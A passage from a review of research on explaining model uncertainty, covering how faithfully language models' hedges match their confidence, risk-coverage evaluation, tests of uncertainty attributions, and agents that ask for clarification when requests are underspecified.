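The models did not stick closely to the phrases they were given. With steering, the explanations covered 15% to 44% of the supplied pairs, and 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied.

Twelve people recruited online ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain prompt and one from each of the two versions of fact-checking CLUE. One of the CLUE versions came first for helpfulness 73% of the time, for avoiding irrelevant or repeated information 76% of the time, and for overall quality 68% of the time. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, a random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time. The result for overall quality is therefore hardly different from chance, and the other two are only a little better. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the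 results as a consistent preference. They also report that each version ranked above the plain prompt, although agreement between the raters was moderate to low.

The raters slightly preferred the version without steering, although steering improved faithfulness scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Neither quality guarantees that the explanation helps anyone decide, and a later controlled experiment with fact-checking CLUE tested directly whether it does.

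The method covers only uncertainty that comes from the supplied evidence. If the uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or a missing study, the model will probably still explain its certainty through three pairs of phrases, because the prompt requires it. The method also needs access to the model's attention weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

### Measuring whether a hedge matches the uncertainty

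The accuracy of a hedge is easier to test than the accuracy of a reason. Accurate hedges would be valuable even without reasons, because a model could hedge answers that it would otherwise withhold. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has typical confidence scores. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstaining would discard 52% of its correct answers.

The usual measure compares how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. Confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict the original one. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer from its wording alone, which researchers estimate with another language model. For a single statement,

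faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model is asked who directed a film and names the same person in 6 of 10 attempts, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the name without hedging, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it adds "probably", its decisiveness falls to 0.65 and its faithfulness rises to 0.95.

To score a whole data set, researchers sort the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, average the faithfulness within each range, and then average the ten results. The result is called the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. The sorting prevents a model that always sounds certain from scoring well just because the questions are easy. Such a model's faithfulness equals its confidence, so its score is the average of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which is 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*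 (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.5 as the worst case for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. A much lower score would require a model to sound most certain when it is least consistent.

However, a model can score well above 0.5 with uninformative wording. If it added "possibly", which has a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer, it would score 0.75 by the same formula. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has started to hedge everything.

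### Prompting and training for accurate hedges

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten data sets. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Tülu families. With ordinary prompts, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, and many answers contained no hedge. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each data set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

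The researchers then wrote metacognitive prompts, which tell a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They also tried the examples without the description. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores were:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | With example hedges | With metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
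| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The example hedges alone produced at least half of the gain for every model, and no score exceeded the 0.75 that constant hedging would earn. Other evidence suggests that such prompts make models hedge more without hedging more selectively. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) gave four models a metacognitive prompt. The average confidence behind different hedges became more similar in all four, so the choice of hedge carried less information. Human raters still preferred the answers from the metacognitive prompts to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

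Eikema and colleagues trained a model on its own answers with hedges added. For each of 5,654 trivia questions, they sampled ten answers from the model, computed the confidence of each, and added the hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the hedge only has to match the model's consistency.

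When the hedges were part of the sentence, training raised the score from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B, and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. OLMo 2 13B also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

Hedging constantly can't explain this gain. On PopQA, the 13B model's hedges ranged from "impossible", in 34% of answers, to "certain", in 2%. If it had assigned the same hedges to answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63. The wording can still confuse readers, because the model sometimes names a director and then calls that answer almost impossible. Eikema and colleagues found that another set of hedges worked equally well, so developers could choose clearer ones.

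A later method trains models to give accurate confidence scores first and adds the hedges afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have the model write several answers to a question, scoring its confidence in each sentence. Training rewards scores that match the model's consistency, and gives extra weight to the better answers if the model also predicts what share of its scores match. If it predicts 80% and the true share is 60%, its accuracy term is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the faithfulness part of the training signal is multiplied by 1.96. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. A second language model then converts the scores into hedges that suit the context.

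A hedge can faithfully reflect a model's confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong name in all ten attempts, its confidence is 1, so a faithful answer would sound certain. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead compares confidence with accuracy, and some recent models do well on it. The average gap between the two was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

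### Results on newer models

The problem with hedges persists in newer models. Yona and colleagues put the typical cMFG score of leading models in 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case users could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by computing each model's average confidence in the sentences that contained a given hedge.

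The average confidence for each hedge was fairly stable within one data set but less so across data sets. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting confidence from the hedge rose from 0.11 to 0.26 when the averages came from a different data set. The averages also differed little between hedges. For the two Gemini 3 models, they typically varied by only 8% of their mean. If the mean were 0.8, the averages for most hedges would be within several percentage points of it, so a user would learn almost nothing from seeing "likely" instead of "perhaps".

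Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across data sets, but often because unhedged sentences consistently came at the top. Whether a sentence was hedged was therefore more informative than which hedge it used. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4. The model consistently chose one phrase for each level of likelihood, but when describing how uncertain a probability distribution was, it used moderate phrases regardless of the true uncertainty. The paper's scoring penalises models that avoid extreme language, though some of this caution may be sensible.

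Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, but the doubt expressed in that text may not match their confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of each step with the model's confidence in that step. Reasoning training added hesitation and self-correction to the text of Qwen2.5 7B. On graduate-level science questions, the model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence, estimated from its internal activity, stayed at about 0.92. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Metacognitive prompts brought almost no improvement in the reasoning models.

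The study also suggests that a model may not have one true level of confidence for its words to match. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from the probabilities of the generated words, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. Whether a hedge counts as faithful can therefore depend on how confidence is estimated.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

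All these measures score only how sure an answer sounds. "Probably, but the two studies conflict" and "Probably, but my information may be out of date" would score about the same. A model could learn to say "probably" when it is unsure and then add whichever reason usually follows the word in human writing, regardless of why it is actually unsure.

Yona and colleagues warn of a similar shortcut with hedges, where a model learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its internal state. The reasons given by fact-checking CLUE could have the same problem. The model gives its verdict before its explanation, and when two studies visibly disagree, it can give a plausible explanation by citing the conflict, whether or not the conflict affected the entropy.

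The most direct way to test a stated reason would be to remove it and measure whether the uncertainty falls. Suppose the model gives the vitamin D claim equal probabilities of being supported and refuted, for an entropy of 1 bit, and its stated reason is the conflict between the studies. Researchers could rewrite the second study to agree with the first. If the probability of "supported" rises to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If an equally large change to an unrelated sentence also leaves the entropy at 1 bit, the conflict was probably a real cause. If the entropy stays at 1 bit after the conflict is removed, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. Two causes can each be enough to keep a model unsure, so researchers would also have to remove them together. When an agent's stated reason is incomplete instructions, the equivalent test is to supply the missing detail.

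To test whether a model invents reasons for its uncertainty, the researchers could make the two studies disagree about something that doesn't affect the entropy, such as the year of publication. If the model gives this disagreement as its reason, it is describing the text rather than the source of its uncertainty.

It would also help to know whether the explanation draws on anything inside the model. A second model could read the same claim and evidence and guess why the first was unsure. If its guesses passed the removal test as often as the first model's explanations did, those explanations would not be evidence of self-knowledge, though a fact-checker could still use them. Yona and colleagues mention comparisons between models as one way to test self-knowledge. Another is concept injection, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and check whether its report changes to match.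 Such tests matter most when the cause of the uncertainty, such as a gap in the training data, cannot be found by reading the claim and evidence.

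## Testing the uncertainty score and its explanation

The first two premises are that the uncertainty score is higher when the model is wrong and that the explanation identifies what drives the score. Researchers can test both without users. They have standard tests for the score, but tests for explanations often give conflicting results.

### The risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and colleagues.

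To draw the curve, researchers sort the test cases by confidence and compute the error rate for the most confident case, then for the top two, and so on until they have included every case. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for cervical smears, using the model's highest class probability as its confidence. If the score is useful, risk falls as coverage falls. Rejecting cases at random keeps risk at the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline.

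Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The clinic flags the 150 scans with the highest uncertainty, and 60 of the errors are among them.

| Scans | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Flagged as uncertain | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |

The score is clearly useful, since 150 scans chosen at random would contain only about 15 errors, not 60. But if the clinic shows explanations only with flagged scans, they can help correct at most those 60 errors, because nobody reviews the other 40, where the model was confident. The benefit will be smaller than that, because a radiologist would correct some of the 60 without an explanation. If she would correct 45 anyway, the explanations can add at most 15.

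Flagging more scans raises this limit but means more work for the clinic. If the 300 most uncertain scans contained 80 of the errors, it would have to review 150 more scans to catch 20 more errors.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls undetected errors silent failures and defines generalised risk as the number of silent failures divided by all cases, including the rejected ones. In the example, generalised risk is 40/1,000, or 4%, while selective risk is 40/850, or 4.7%.

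The difference matters when researchers summarise a whole curve by the area under it. If the most confident prediction is wrong and the next nine are right, the selective risk is 100% for the first case, 50% for the first two and 10% for the first ten, so one error has a large effect on the area. With generalised risk, the same error adds only 0.1% at every point on the curve.

The area under the generalised curve is the average rate of silent failures over all thresholds. It depends on only two numbers:

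area = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the model's accuracy, and A is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. For a model with 90% accuracy, the area is 0.05 with a random score (A = 0.5), 0.023 with A = 0.8, and 0.005 with a perfect score (A = 1).

When Traub and colleagues switched to this measure, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six data sets. On one set of small photographs, a method had scored better on the older measure despite being less accurate and ranking its errors worse. This happened because the better method made a few very confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Some confident errors may therefore be mistakes in the test data.

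Whether an uncertainty score is higher where the model errs also depends on the data. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* measured the correlation between several uncertainty scores and the size of the model's error. On records for predicting colorectal cancer, the correlation was 0.70 for entropy but −0.26 for deep ensembles, although the ensemble result varied widely between runs. Deep ensembles, the supposed gold standard, thus tended to be more certain where their errors were larger. Only 2.6% of the people in the data had cancer, so one possible cause is that the ensembles confidently missed these rare cases. Even a faithful explanation of such a score would direct attention to the wrong cases.

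### Planting a known source of noise

One way to test whether an explanation identifies the right cause of uncertainty is to build a known cause into the data. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023) simulated data with 75 features. Seventy determined the mean of the outcome, and the other five determined only how much it varied around that mean, so an explanation of the uncertainty should identify those five. They also added five such noise features to real data sets, including one on red wine quality.

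Their own method adds a second output to a network to predict the variance, then applies an ordinary attribution method to that output. They compared it with CLUE, a counterfactual method, and with a version of Watson and colleagues' Shapley method that explains a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. The scores below are the average share of the five noise features that appear among an explanation's top five.

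| Method | Simulated data, simple noise | Simulated data, complex noise | Wine, simple noise | Wine, complex noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the variance output | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients for the variance output | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Watson and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual CLUE | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
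| Choosing five features at random | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With simple noise, the standard deviation is the sum of the five features' absolute values. Complex noise also involves their squares and products. The wine scores don't fall with complex noise, probably because the researchers enlarged that training set fiftyfold.

On the simulated data, counterfactual CLUE did no better than chance. But the scores are averages over all test cases, including many where the model was already fairly certain, so searching for a more certain input could yield little improvement. When the researchers averaged CLUE's explanations over the 200 most uncertain cases, nearly all of the top five features were correct. CLUE may therefore show what generally makes a model uncertain, even if it is unreliable for a single patient.

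Iversen and colleagues also built a test from images that each contain a white digit and a grey digit. The label is a random number whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey one. With a white 7 and a grey 2, the label is usually between 5 and 9. An explanation of the uncertainty should highlight the grey digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation did this best, while integrated gradients highlighted both digits about equally.

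Planted noise tests whether an explanation matches the data, which isn't quite the same as matching the model. If a network never learned that a feature controls the noise, a faithful explanation would leave the feature out and score badly. Iversen and colleagues reduced this problem by first checking that the predicted variance was accurate.

The planted features were also unusually easy to separate from the others, because they affected only the noise. In real data, one input often affects both the prediction and the uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) studied a network that corrects gyroscope readings and found that the gyroscope for one axis contributed most to both.

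A further test used the original data, without planted noise. The researchers perturbed the three features that each method ranked as contributing most to the uncertainty, and measured how much this reduced the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual errors. On aircraft-control data, the correlation fell by 0.17 for the Shapley version of their method and by 0.03 for counterfactual CLUE. On the wine data, it changed by less than 0.005 for every method, which the researchers attribute to the data set being too small for uncertainty to be learned easily. So even when a method finds planted noise in a data set, there may be no evidence that it finds the natural causes of uncertainty there.

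### Removing the blamed features and retraining

Remove-and-retrain was originally a test for prediction explanations. Researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and train a new model without them. Without retraining, accuracy may fall only because the model has never seen such incomplete inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, if the explanation is faithful, removing these features should reduce accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

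*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* calculates each feature's share of the uncertainty by multiplying the error in reconstructing the feature by its importance to the prediction. The researchers removed the features with the largest shares, retrained the model and treated higher performance, rather than lower, as evidence of a better explanation. On the colorectal cancer data, performance was higher and more stable than when they chose which features to remove by reconstruction error alone.

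However, performance can also stay high because the removed features were of little use for prediction. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a noisy blood marker, the patient's temperature and, by mistake, the patient's locker number. One explanation correctly attributes most of the uncertainty to the blood marker, and another attributes it to the locker number. Retraining without the marker lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%, while retraining without the locker number leaves it at 85%, so the test would favour the wrong explanation.

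Weighting by importance gives some protection, because an unused feature gets a share of zero. But a model can use redundant features. If the records contain temperatures from two thermometers, removing one may not reduce accuracy, whether or not that feature caused any uncertainty. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random removal or whether uncertainty fell after retraining.

Removing a feature can lower a model's stated uncertainty without making its predictions more reliable. In Watson and colleagues' example, Z is the standard deviation of the outcome. A model retrained without Z would have to give every case the same standard deviation, about 0.58. For a case where Z is 0.9, the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.9 to 0.58, but the prediction would be just as unreliable as before.

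The test would be more convincing if it also measured how well the score tracks errors after retraining. Without Z, the predictions would be just as accurate, but the score would no longer distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones. Removing a locker number would change neither the accuracy nor the score's usefulness. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) similarly suggests that, for explanations of predictions, retraining tests that mislead on their own may still be informative in combination.

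Correcting the cause an explanation gives for uncertainty tests the explanation more directly than removing a feature does. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts a language model's uncertain answers by whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. The researchers then clarified the questions and compared how much the uncertainty fell in each group. It fell significantly where the method had attributed it to ambiguity. This tests whether the explanation identifies something a user could fix, which removing a feature cannot show.

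### Stability and agreement between methods

Some tests don't require knowing the true cause of the uncertainty. Researchers can check whether the explanation changes when they explain the same case again or alter the input slightly, or whether two methods rank the same features highest. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) discusses such measures for explanations of predictions, on which methods often disagree.

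Prediction explanations also tend to be worse when the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added meaningless random features to several data sets and retrained the models. The explanations gave much more weight to these features in cases with high epistemic uncertainty. This could affect covariance-based attribution, which combines several prediction explanations, although that method is meant to detect this kind of instability.

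Neither stability nor agreement between methods is evidence that an explanation is faithful. A method that attributed the uncertainty to the patient's age in every case would be perfectly stable, and two methods with the same flaw would produce matching explanations.

### An evaluation with eight measures

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, published in 2026, adapts several of these tests to uncertainty attributions and applies them together. It evaluates five properties:

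- **Correctness.** Replacing the most blamed features with neutral values should reduce the uncertainty quickly.
- **Consistency.** Explaining the same input again should give the same result. The researchers compare both the shares themselves and the order in which they rank the features.
- **Continuity.** Similar inputs with similar uncertainty should have similar explanations.
- **Compactness.** The explanation should concentrate on a few features.
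- **Conveyance.** Added uncertainty should appear in the right place. One measure makes a single feature extreme and checks whether it rises in the ranking. Two others compare the explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network.

The researchers used covariance-based attribution, keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. To obtain several predictions, they used Monte Carlo dropout and Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. They combined these with five attribution methods on the 11 features of a wine data set and four on images of handwritten digits, using 500 test cases from each data set.

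These are the main results for wine with dropout. Input × gradient multiplies each feature by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature, and LIME fits a simple model around each case.

| Measure | Better | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lower | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
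| Consistency of ranking | Higher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Continuity | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Compactness | Lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance: rise in rank | Higher | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance: match with approximation (ranking) | Higher | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The first three methods did better than Shapley sampling and LIME on almost every measure. This was expected, because Shapley sampling and LIME rely on random sampling, which doesn't suit covariance-based attribution. But the two groups scored nearly the same on correctness, the measure that most directly tests faithfulness.

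Sampled Shapley values had the best continuity score but almost no consistency in how they ranked the features. Their compactness score of 2.38 suggests that they gave every feature nearly the same share, since the maximum for 11 features is 2.40, when all shares are equal. That would explain both results, because nearly equal shares hardly change between similar inputs, but tiny random differences determine their order. The method scored 0.96 on the other consistency measure, which did not reveal this problem because it compares the shares themselves.

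The rise-in-rank measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the change in rank by the original rank, so a feature that moves from eighth to second scores 0.75, while one that moves from second to eighth scores −3. An explanation that reordered the 11 features at random would therefore average about −0.65, not zero, so the −0.50 for sampled Shapley values is close to chance.

The researchers inverted the colours of random patches and expected these patches to receive more of the uncertainty. On the digits, every method repeated its rankings almost perfectly, but every average change in rank was negative, from −0.14 to −0.44. The researchers say either the explanations or the test could be at fault. Because falls count for more than rises, a negative average doesn't show that most patches moved down.

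Dropconnect improved the correctness score for every attribution method, from about 0.75 to 0.50 on the digits (lower is better). It also brought most explanations closer to the mathematical approximation. But the researchers applied dropconnect only to the network's last layer, where a linear approximation is more likely to hold, while they applied dropout to several layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dropconnect itself is better than dropout.

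They then tested whether each measure orders the explanation methods similarly across pairs of test cases, as a reliable measure should. For correctness, the average rank correlation was 0.85 on wine but only 0.26 on the digits. For the rise in rank, it was 0.62 on wine and 0.03 on the digits. The correctness measure is also harder to trust because replacing a feature can create an unfamiliar input and so add new uncertainty. The two kinds of conveyance measure were almost uncorrelated. The researchers conclude that the two capture different aspects of conveyance, but one of them may not measure conveyance at all.

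The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough, because each assesses a different quality and its reliability depends on the data. A developer who used only continuity would choose sampled Shapley values for the wine model, even though the rankings from that method were almost random. The researchers describe their experiments as illustrations rather than general findings, and call for new measures of correctness.

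Developers have to test the whole combination of model, uncertainty score and attribution method on their own data, because the same attribution method can do well in one test and badly in another. Shapley values did badly here but did best in most of the tests by Iversen and colleagues, who used them to explain a single variance output instead of comparing noisy explanations from many predictions. Integrated gradients did well here on the wine data but badly on the images with two digits.

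### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can match what an expert expects without being faithful to the model. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* includes a retinal scan that the model misclassified, and the explanation of its uncertainty highlights a swelling typical of the correct diagnosis. The researchers treat this as a sign of a good explanation because the region is medically meaningful. But the model got the scan wrong, so it may not have been using the region as a doctor would. They could test this by altering the swelling and measuring the change in uncertainty.

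A feature can support a model's prediction and also make the model unsure. For example, the size of a very large house is a good reason to predict a high price, but also a reason for uncertainty, because the training data contain few houses that large. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* gives this as a counterexample to some researchers' assumption that the features that make a model unsure should count against its prediction. A test based on that assumption would penalise a method for correctly attributing the uncertainty to the size.

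Plausible explanations are risky because people tend to feel confirmed when an explanation matches what they already think. In a small study, some clinicians became more confident in wrong predictions because the explanations matched their own doubts. Measures of verbal faithfulness can't detect this problem because they don't test the reasons the explanations give.

Suppose a radiologist suspects that blur is making the software unsure, but the real cause is a rare anatomy. An explanation that cites blur will seem right to her, while a faithful one that cites the anatomy may seem wrong at first, even though she could learn something new only from the faithful one. If researchers asked her to rate both explanations, she might well prefer the one that cites blur.

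## Whether the cause of uncertainty tells a system what to do

The third premise is that different causes of uncertainty call for different actions. Suppose a clinic's software gives four chest X-rays the same probability of pneumonia, 0.5, and so the same entropy, 1 bit. One film is blurred, and a retake would probably settle it. One shows a rare condition that a specialist would recognise. One is clear, but the referral omits the patient's past lung surgery, which would explain the shadow. Even experienced radiologists disagree about the last, and nobody can settle it until the shadow grows or clears.

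Suppose also that the loss is 1 for an error, 0.05 for a retake or a question, and 0.20 for consulting a specialist. The table gives the chance of error after each action.

| Film | Answer now | Retake | Ask | Send to specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Incomplete referral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Disputed among experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

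A clinic that sees only the score has to treat all four films alike. If they are equally common, the average loss is 0.50 for answering now, 0.60 for sending every case to the specialist, and 0.45 for either retaking every film or asking about every patient. If the clinic chooses by cause, the loss is 0.15 for the blurred film, 0.15 for the incomplete referral and 0.30 for the rare condition. The loss for the disputed film is still 0.50, because the clinic's best option is to answer at once and report both possibilities, so the average is 0.275.

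This saving depends on identifying the cause correctly. If the software always named a wrong cause, choosing each of the other three equally often, the average cost would be 0.575. It has to be right in at least 42% of cases to beat retaking every film, and random guessing would be right in 25%. The saving also shrinks when most of the uncertain films share one cause. If 80% of them were blurred and the rest were evenly split among the other causes, the average cost would be 0.23 for retaking every film and 0.18 for choosing by cause.

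The specialist may also be able to order a retake or question the patient herself. Sending her everything would then cost 0.40 on average, even if her retakes and questions were free. That is still more than 0.275, but the software wouldn't need to identify any causes.

In work on agents, Lin and colleagues use "intervention advantage" to mean how much acting differently now would change the outcome. The blurred film and the disputed film have the same score, but retaking the blurred one lowers the expected loss by 0.35, while retaking the disputed one raises it by 0.05.

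### Missing details and the two-way split

Dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not settle what to do about the incomplete referral. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division breaks down in conversation. Given only what the user has written so far, uncertainty about a missing detail is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the system can reduce that uncertainty by asking for the detail, so it is also epistemic.

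They draw on an older engineering argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that such uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking questions, then aleatoric, and epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. The label therefore depends on what someone intends to do about the uncertainty, so a system can't use it to decide what to do.

One could avoid the contradiction by counting uncertainty as reducible only if more training data would reduce it. Uncertainty from the missing detail is then clearly aleatoric, but so is uncertainty from the experts' disagreement about the film, and asking a question resolves only the first. CREDENCE's routing rule has this problem, since it sends reviews that lack information to human reviewers instead of asking the writers.

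Kirchhof and colleagues also find conflicts between definitions of uncertainty outside conversation. Suppose training leaves only two plausible models, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would call it maximal here. Others, who define it by how many models remain plausible, would call it close to zero because only two remain.

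The estimates are hard to separate in practice too. In a study by Mucsányi and colleagues that the paper cites, aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, including deep ensembles. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among annotators. If both estimates are high for the same cases, a rule that compares them can seldom distinguish a blurred film from a rare condition.

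Kirchhof and colleagues therefore propose treating underspecification as a category of its own. It takes two forms. Sometimes the user leaves out a fact, as in "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. An earlier study found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. At other times the task itself is unclear, and the probability of a response y to a message x is then an average over the possible tasks t:

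P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

Suppose a doctor writes "Check this report" and is equally likely to want the spelling or the diagnosis checked. Even if the model assigns the right response to each task a probability of 0.98, each has an overall probability of only 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Training the model on more medical data would hardly change this, because the uncertainty is about what the doctor wants.

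A separate category doesn't guarantee that asking the user will work. Users can usually say which task they meant, but Kirchhof and colleagues point out that they may not have the missing fact. For example, a patient may not remember which operation they had.

The paper also defends the older approach in some settings. The two-way split is still useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next. If another automated system receives the uncertainty estimate, a number with a threshold is simpler than an explanation in words. A system that routes cases could therefore use several numbers, one for each action it can take.

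Kirchhof and colleagues recommend choosing uncertainty estimates to suit the task. One existing method first checks whether an input is too far from the training data, and then whether the classifier is unsure between classes. Either check can make the system abstain, and the developer doesn't have to decide which kind of uncertainty each one measures.

Some work on language-model agents sorts uncertainty into categories that correspond more directly to actions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that diagnoses whether an agent's uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge, a limit on its abilities or an ambiguous query, and chooses the action accordingly. The paper presents this as an advance over abstaining whenever uncertainty is high, because abstaining is safe but can make the agent less helpful.

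### Rating the request separately from the action

Gregory Matsnev tested a simple version of this idea in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. A single confidence score may be low because many products look alike or because the user didn't say which colour they wanted, and only the second problem calls for a question. At every step, Matsnev's agents therefore rated their uncertainty about the request, explained that rating, chose an action, and then rated their confidence that the action would bring the task closer to completion. They had to ask for clarification if their uncertainty about the request was 0.5 or more.

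The experiment used two benchmarks in which half the tasks lacked a detail. In a simulated online shop, Matsnev removed features such as colour or material from the request and left only the product type and price limit. In a text-based household simulation, he removed either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and could continue. Five language models attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each method.

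The main comparison was with agents that gave a single confidence score and were also prompted to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Precision is the share of an agent's requests for clarification that concerned incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked for clarification. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

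| Model | Shop, one score | Shop, two ratings | Household, one score | Household, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

F1 rose by about 0.28 on average on each benchmark. It was also about 0.21 higher than with a third method, in which agents gave a single score but kept their earlier scores and explanations in memory.

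These gains are less impressive than they look, because an agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Only GLM-4.7 beat that in the shop, and only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS beat it in the household, by a small margin. In the shop, about a quarter of the requests from GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS concerned incomplete tasks, although half of all tasks were incomplete. In the household, GPT-5.1 was right 94% of the time when it asked, but it missed about half of the incomplete tasks.

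The prompts differed in more than the number of ratings. Agents with two ratings had to ask above the threshold and were told to "be meticulous" in looking for choices the user had left open. The others had only a general instruction to seek clarification. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pressing the agents harder to ask, rather than from separating the causes of uncertainty. A comparison group with the same instructions and a single score would help settle this.

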